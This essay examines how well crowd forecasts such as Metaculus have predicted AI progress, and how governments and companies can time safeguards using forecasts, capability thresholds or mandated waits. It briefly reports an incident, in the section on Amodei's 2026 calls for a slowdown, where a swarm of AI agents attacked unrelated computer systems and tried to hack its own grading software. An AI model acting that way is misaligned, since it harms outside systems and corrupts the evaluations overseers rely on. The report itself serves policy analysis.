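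Other events suggest that crowd forecasts sometimes shift before major releases. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), the writer Gwern noted that the forecast date for the harder question drifted later throughout 2021 and seemed to reverse direction in December, months before Gato, PaLM or DALL-E 2. Another commenter thought the data were too noisy to tell which month the change began, and suggested that researchers had by then begun to talk about getting language models to write out their reasoning.

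### Betting on the next revision

If crowds trail progress, someone should be able to predict their next revision. Two examples from Metaculus test this directly.

In 2020 Metaculus opened a question asking when its top forecasters would, as of 1 July 2022, expect the first AGI. This probably referred to the easier of its AGI questions, since the harder one did not yet exist. When forecasting closed on 26 April 2022, the crowd's median was May 2035. Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020) records the answer as June 2030, five years earlier than the crowd's median. The crowd had given less than a 25% chance to a date that early.

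DeepMind announced Gato after the question closed but before it resolved, so the crowd missed a revision that it could have predicted only by anticipating Gato. Yudkowsky and Johnston disagreed in May 2022 about whether the crowd should have seen it coming. One miss of that size is not strong evidence either way, since results fall outside the middle half of a well-calibrated forecast range half the time.

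In March 2023 a commenter under Leong's post assumed instead that the revisions would continue. A straight line through the harder question's history showed the forecast date moving 5.5 years earlier each year, so that it would match the current date on 9 October 2025. When the line used only forecasts since the start of 2022, the rate was 16 years per year and the two dates would match on 31 October 2023.

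Both predictions were badly wrong. The steep fall of 2022 did not continue, and the crowd's date was October 2031 that spring and January 2032 at the end of 2024. Anyone who took the drop as a reason to "update all the way" would have moved to a date that the crowd never came near and that has now passed.

Crowds can also be slow to carry a revision from one question to another. A Metaculus question covers how many months will pass between weak AGI and superintelligence. A superintelligence should be able to meet the harder AGI criteria, so this gap should be at least as long as the gap between the crowd's dates for weak AGI and for AGI under the harder criteria. In March 2023 the crowd put the gap to superintelligence at 42.6 months, while its two AGI dates were 69 months apart. By July 2026 the figures were 28 and 38 months. Medians from different questions don't subtract exactly, which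 may explain part of the mismatch. But only 357 people had forecast the superintelligence gap, about a fifth as many as had forecast either AGI date, and few of them are likely to have compared the numbers.

### Momentum and belief movement

Two analysts have checked many Metaculus questions for signs that the crowd revises its forecasts slowly. One tested whether a rise in the crowd's probability one day predicted another rise the next. Across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a rise tended to be followed by a fall.

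This reversal probably reflects noise. One odd forecast can lift a crowd of ten from 60% to 63%, and the next forecaster can bring it back to 60%, without anyone having learned anything. Questions with more forecasters, where each forecast matters less, showed slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, so a ten-point rise today predicts a further rise of one point tomorrow. The analyst was not convinced that this momentum was real.

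A correlation that small can't account for revisions that run in one direction for years. But a daily test is badly suited to finding such revisions, because someone who looks at a question twice a year and corrects half of their error each time will have almost no effect on the correlation between one day's revision and the next. The questions also covered every subject, and crowds may update quickly on elections but slowly on AI.

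In March 2023, Vasco Grilo compared belief movement with the fall in uncertainty on 5,335 of the site's questions, 199 of them about AI. If forecasts are rational, the two should be equal on average. He used only the second half of each question's life because he expected early forecasts to be unreliable.

| | All questions | AI questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief movement | 0.0238 | 0.0219 |
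| Average fall in uncertainty | 0.0191 | 0.0144 |
| Movement as a multiple of the fall | 1.25 | 1.52 |

Both groups moved too much, whereas sluggish forecasters would move too little. Grilo could not reject rational updating, but he tested each question separately and averaged the results, and a single question is nearly always too weak a test to reject anything. Together, the AI questions contain about 4.4 units of movement, more than the three that Augenblick and Rabin recommend, so a pooled test might have been informative.

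Among the 33 AI questions that had settled, those with more excess movement also had worse scores. A reader pointed out that surprising events may cause both, since an unexpected turn makes a question harder to forecast and more likely to swing. The analysis also left out the first half of each question's life, when a late forecast would be most visible.

### Scores on AI questions

Grilo's other finding attracted more attention. The crowd's Brier score, averaged over the whole time questions were open, was 0.126 on all subjects but 0.237 on AI. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so some readers concluded that the crowd's AI forecasts were little better than chance.

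Metaculus objected that this covered only some of its AI questions. On all 64 that had settled, the crowd scored 0.207. A second combined forecast, which gave more weight to members with good records, scored 0.182. Metaculus also argued that 0.207 can be a good score on hard questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 40% expects to score

0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24

and will score worse than 0.207 on anything with a true probability between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation of the 64 questions, a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

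That is stronger evidence of the crowd's calibration than of its foresight. A forecaster who knows only that about 37% of the questions end in yes can answer 37% every time and score about 0.23. The crowd did only slightly better.

The Metaculus crowd did much better on questions with a numerical answer, such as a date or a benchmark score. Metaculus scored 88 of these with a measure that averages the Brier score over every possible threshold. The crowd scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the whole range. Part of that gain may be easy to achieve, because the range often includes values nobody would expect.

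Neither total shows when the crowd became accurate. In comments under Leong's post, Leong's readers could find Grilo's breakdown by the time remaining before each question settled:

| Time before settlement | All questions | AI questions | Number of AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| At settlement | 0.092 | 0.198 | 46 |
| 1 month | 0.112 | 0.205 | 40 |
| 6 months | 0.127 | 0.240 | 21 |
| 1 year | 0.145 | 0.254 | 13 |

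A year ahead, the crowd's AI forecasts were no better than always answering 50%, and they improved only as the questions came closer to resolving. Forecasts that follow progress would produce this pattern, which can't be checked in forecasts of AGI dates because nobody knows the answers yet. But the year-ahead result rests on only 13 questions. They are not the same set as the 46 scored closest to resolution, many of which had been open for less than a year. A high Brier score also doesn't show whether the crowd expected too little progress or too much. Many of the questions concerned laws, company strategies or funding, where slow recognition of AI progress would hardly matter.

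Newer scores don't settle the point. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, includes a test on 177 past Metaculus questions. The human crowd scored 0.095 and a language model scored 0.093 after a statistical adjustment (lower is better). Those questions covered many subjects, and the model's advantage did not reappear on another set.

### Two thin markets

A probability on Manifold can rest on very little trading. *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened when the Metaculus date for the easier question was 18 October 2025, which implied a chance above 50%. By March 2025 the Manifold price was 29%. The Metaculus forecast had also fallen. In December 2024 it gave a 25% chance by 10 September 2025 and a 50% chance by 11 December 2026, or about 31% by the end of 2025 if the probability rose evenly between those dates.

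The market therefore did not visibly lead the crowd. Both had moved in the right direction, since no system met the Metaculus criteria in 2025. One trader bet on "no" because of the question's terms, which included a video game and required a single system, rather than because of AI progress. Another refused to bet large sums on a result that unnamed "industry experts" would decide.

The prediction market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* stood at 60% in April 2025 and 47% in October. Only five people joined its 43 traders in that time. If the chance of success had been the same every month, the price should have fallen to about 24% by October because little time remained. It may have stayed higher because traders saw encouraging results, and one wrote that AI was getting close. But the organiser had promised to settle the market by personal judgment if no clear result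 appeared, so the price did not have to fall as the deadline approached. Five new traders are too few to tell these explanations apart.

A contract on AI winning gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad would suit an event study much better than one on solving a famous mathematics problem. The exam took place on known days in July, and the companies announced their results within a week. The price the day before the exam would measure anticipation, the jump at the announcement would measure surprise, and any further rise would measure delay. There is no set date for solving a famous problem, and OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem before outside traders knew of the attempt. A contract on a FrontierMath threshold falls between the two, because the test is public but each company chooses when to run it and publish the result.

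The history of Metaculus's AGI forecasts supports a narrower criticism than the one critics make. The crowd was already revising its forecasts before ChatGPT, and its revisions were not predictable enough for anyone to forecast better by extrapolating them. Some of its moves in 2025 and 2026 came weeks after the releases that probably caused them, but several soon reversed, which suggests that the crowd follows the latest mood in both directions. Only questions with known answers can show lasting under-reaction, and the crowd's early AI forecasts on those were poor.

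## What late forecasts mean for preparedness

A late forecast does harm when people use it to decide when to start work. Governments and companies need time to pass laws, hire inspectors and build safeguards. If a safeguard takes 18 months to build, work on it must begin at least 18 months before the capability arrives. A forecast that misses the date by years can still prompt people to start in time, while one with a smaller error can leave them unprotected.

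### Planning for the median date or an earlier one

Suppose that in January 2027 a government wants a safeguard ready before AI can do some dangerous task. It consults two forecasters, and both give January 2033 as their median date for when AI will be able to do the task. One is very unsure and sees a 10% chance by July 2028, while the other is confident and doesn't see a 10% chance until January 2031. AI turns out to be able to do the task in January 2029, four years before the median date. If the government hasn't started work on the safeguard by then, it starts immediately.

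| Plan | Planned start | Actual start | Safeguard ready | Time unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be ready by the median date (either forecaster) | July 2031 | January 2029 | July 2030 | 18 months |
| Be ready by the confident forecaster's 10% date | July 2029 | January 2029 | July 2030 | 18 months |
| Be ready by the unsure forecaster's 10% date | January 2027 | January 2027 | July 2028 | none |

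The two forecasters' medians were equally late, but the unsure forecaster gave the government enough warning, while the confident one gave too little even for a cautious plan. A range that is too narrow can therefore do more damage to planning than a late median. The contestants who forecast the 2022 score on the MATH benchmark gave ranges that were too narrow, treating the eventual result as almost impossible.

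How early a date to plan for depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let c be the cost of having the safeguard ready one month too soon, h the harm from one month without it, and p the chance that the capability will arrive within the lead time. If the government waits another month before starting, it saves c if the capability is further away than the lead time, and loses h if it is closer. It should therefore start as soon as

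p > c / (c + h)

If an unprotected month is only as bad as a wasted one, the government should start when p reaches 50%, which means planning for the median date. If an unprotected month is nine times as bad, it should start at 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%. Sarma and colleagues recommend that security policies assume the shorter of the plausible timelines for much the same reason. They think being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability is far worse than building the means to test for it too early. The median date, which is the headline figure in most surveys and on most forecasting sites, is the wrong one for setting such policies.

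### A virology threshold that AI crossed years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028, how that chance would change if AI reached certain capabilities, and when AI would reach them.

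One of those capabilities was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030. The institute then compared AI with the virologists, working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. AI had probably also met a second threshold, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

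According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers ran this comparison only after seeing the forecasts. The forecasters may therefore have misjudged how good AI already was as well as how fast it would improve. Better measurement would have corrected the first error even if forecasting had not improved.

The median expert put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. Since such an epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, that reduction would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. If the experts' estimates are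 right, this is the annual harm h in the arithmetic above.

If a screening law takes 18 months to pass and enforce, legislators would have had to start in October 2023 to be ready when o3 crossed the threshold. Legislators planning for a date after 2030 would not start before mid-2029. Even a 10% chance of a crossing in the middle of the decade might have justified starting sooner, but the institute's headline dates are medians, so they don't show how many participants gave it that chance.

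### Forecasts of OpenAI's risk levels

The AI Digest survey, taken in the winter of 2024–25, shows that a forecast can be wrong by the usual standard and still be useful. OpenAI's 2023 safety framework rated the company's models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas. Respondents forecast whether each rating would rise during 2025.

| Area | Rise | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
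| Model autonomy | low to medium | 65% | yes |
| Cybersecurity | low to medium | 60% | yes |
| Persuasion | medium to high | 40% | OpenAI removed the category |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | medium to high | 30% | yes |

The three settled forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three questions about one company's models are too few to judge anyone's skill. According to Epoch AI, many respondents doubted that models would help experts invent truly new threats, and they were right. But the rating would also rise if a model gave meaningful help to someone with only basic training, and that happened sooner than they expected.

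These respondents thought the rise in biological risk unlikely, but the 30% chance they gave it was enough warning to act on. A government that thought a month without protection was nine times as bad as a month of unneeded preparation would have needed only a 10% chance to start work.

### Waiting for an alarm

Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* that people who doubt the forecasts cannot wait for an event that makes the danger obvious, because no such event will come. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which researchers let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. A student who was alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. In Yudkowsky's reading, people hesitate because they fear looking foolish, and a fire alarm works by making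 it socially acceptable to leave.

In "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence," Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to produce only ambiguous warning signs, because people can always explain an impressive result away. When a computer beat the world chess champion, researchers learned mainly that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Experts close to a breakthrough may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he produced one.

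A reader of the essay replied that someone rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up always expects to need 20 more rolls, much as the Metaculus date for the easier AGI question stayed two years away. This may excuse the forecasters, but it makes planning harder. If a safeguard takes 18 rolls to build, a planner who waits for the expected wait to fall to 18 never starts, because it stays at 20. Yet the chance of a 1 within the next 18 rolls is always 60%.

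Katja Grace of AI Impacts (2021) disputed the comparison with fire alarms, pointing out that people often ignore real ones. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. Grace thinks people usually escape danger as evidence accumulates, discussion continues and a few individuals risk embarrassment by speaking first. Fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it.

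Events since then support parts of both accounts. In April 2022, as Metaculus forecasters moved their dates earlier in response to new models, a member of the effective altruism community posted a call to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". The writer soon retracted it in *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*, apologising for raising the alarm and calling the post "rash and ill-conceived", but standing by its claims about how soon human-level AI might come. This is much as Yudkowsky would have predicted.

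ChatGPT and GPT-4 moved researchers' forecasts, and a 2023 open letter called for a pause, but governments did not impose major restrictions. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI has since passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that designers meant to last for years. They add that no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, came closest to an alarm. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) summarises an essay that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published that June. Amodei wrote that for years companies had asked governments only for modest measures such as transparency laws, because policymakers looked at what AI could do at the time. Because he now considered the evidence "undeniable", he asked for mandatory testing of models for cyber,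 biological and other risks, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

Companies took about two months to go from the model to a proposal, but much of what they needed to carry out the proposals did not yet exist. OpenAI published its proposal eight days before Anthropic. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) found that OpenAI's proposal left most of the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors still to be built. In September, a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) asked AI companies to agree among themselves on a slower pace, without waiting for legislation, because AI was moving so fast.

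Amodei called for a slowdown again that month, in response to faster progress over the summer and an incident involving OpenAI. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the software that was grading it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) admitted that people could easily dismiss the incident because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. By early December 2026, according to the newsletter Transformer, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law.

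Concern built gradually, as Grace expected, and reached Congress without any single event settling the argument. But eight months after Mythos Preview, the United States still had no federal law of this kind, and any such law would take more time to put into effect after it passed.

### Forecasts, thresholds and fixed waits

Governments and companies can time their safeguards in three ways. They can act when a forecast reaches a set probability. They can act when a test shows that a model has reached a given capability. Or they can require a fixed wait after each new model, regardless of the forecasts.

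AI companies' safety frameworks mostly use thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI test new models for dangerous capabilities, publish the results and add protections when a model crosses a threshold. This removes the need for forecasts only if the protections take no time to build. Otherwise the company has to set the threshold below the dangerous level and guess how long models will take to get from one to the other.

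The AI time horizon at which work on a safeguard must start depends on the same disputed trend that made the forecasts late. Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months and must be ready when AI can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of work. If the time horizon doubles every 131 days, it grows about 18-fold in 18 months, so work must start when the horizon reaches nine hours. If it doubles every 196 days, work can wait until 23 hours. At METR's fastest rate, a doubling every 89 days, work must start at just over two hours.

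A threshold must also be one that would change people's minds if AI crossed it. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The experts gave a median 20% chance that the pace of AI progress would triple before 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8%. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' would barely change, at 20.5%. Neither group would learn much from AI beating humans on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, because many already expected that by 2027.

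Even a good threshold would not settle the policy argument. The experts gave each of four extreme outcomes, including a COVID-scale disaster, a median chance above 18%, while the superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Assuming that progress tripled did not close that gap. Whoever sets a threshold can also change it, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its framework.

Fixed waits require the least foresight. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

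Such a wait can work without anyone predicting when a capability will arrive, but somebody has to estimate how long the necessary checks and repairs will take. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, so 14 days may be enough to find a problem but is unlikely to be enough to fix a serious one. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research. If every wait delayed progress by its full length, the delays would add up to about a year after four generations of models with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and 26 with a 14-day wait.

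A fixed wait is also far too short for a safeguard that takes 18 months to start, and the wait would itself require a law. The SAFE AI Act, one of the proposals in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer reports that most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028, more than two years after Mythos Preview. Legislators who choose such a timetable are implicitly forecasting that the measures will still be useful by then.

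### What a sudden jump does

The jump to Mythos Preview tests all three approaches. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence, Epoch AI judged that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

A forecast-based plan still works after such a jump only if it has at least seven months to spare. In the earlier example, the government that planned for the unsure forecaster's 10% date had its safeguard ready six months early. If the capability had arrived seven months sooner, the safeguard would have been a month late. The other plans would have been no worse, because they already left the government unprotected for the full 18 months.

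A threshold warning comes too late if one model passes both the warning level and the dangerous level at once. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software. In effect, this added a delay after the threshold. But a developer can delay only its own model, and the time gained runs out when a competitor releases something similar.

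A fixed wait starts when the new model exists, so an unexpected jump in capability doesn't shorten it. But evaluators have to examine a much more capable system in the same number of days. A rule could make the wait longer for models that are further ahead of the trend, though someone would have to measure the jump first, and METR's best test can no longer measure the strongest models reliably.

### The cost of starting too early

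Acting early has drawbacks that are easy to overlook, because nobody can point to the research that a rule prevented. Sarma and colleagues list several. Compliance is easier for large companies than for start-ups, restrictions can hamper defensive uses of AI, and money spent on speculative dangers is not available for present ones. They also warn that people can use the case for preparing early to justify almost any spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. In the formula, a large enough h makes almost any p sufficient.

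Forecasts of one biology trial were too bold. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the trial, in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt the laboratory work involved in reconstructing a virus. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025, some of them without their biological safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares those predictions with what happened.

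| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Novices who completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the trial, AI gave novices no measurable help at the bench. About five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, but the median forecaster had expected AI to more than double the success rate. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tests as novices without it. Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a written test, but they expected it to help novices at the bench too soon.

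This also weakens the virology test as a trigger for action. In the earlier study, experts said that an AI passing it would raise the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. After o3 passed, the forecasters in the laboratory study put the risk at 0.3%, then lowered it to 0.2% when they learned the trial's results. The two studies had different participants and slightly different definitions of an epidemic, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that a test result alarms people less than they expected it to, or that forecasters had learned in the meantime how much practical skill the test doesn't measure.

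False alarms can damage a government's credibility, which is harder to recover than money. A government that starts preparing whenever the chance of a danger reaches 10% should expect the danger not to arrive on time in nine cases out of ten. Critics will call these false alarms, even if every probability was right. Overbold forecasts from company leaders may also lead people who remember them to discount the next warning. Officials can limit the damage by publishing the probability and costs they are acting on before anyone knows the outcome.

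Governments can also split the work so that the cheap part comes first. Sarma and colleagues favour measures that are useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise within government and the ability to evaluate AI systems. Suppose an 18-month safeguard starts with 12 months of writing standards and training assessors, at a tenth of the total cost, and the expensive work takes the last six months. A government that does the cheap part in advance needs only six more months to finish. In the earlier example, it could have relied on the confident forecaster, started the expensive part only when the capability arrived in January 2029, and gone six months without protection instead of 18.
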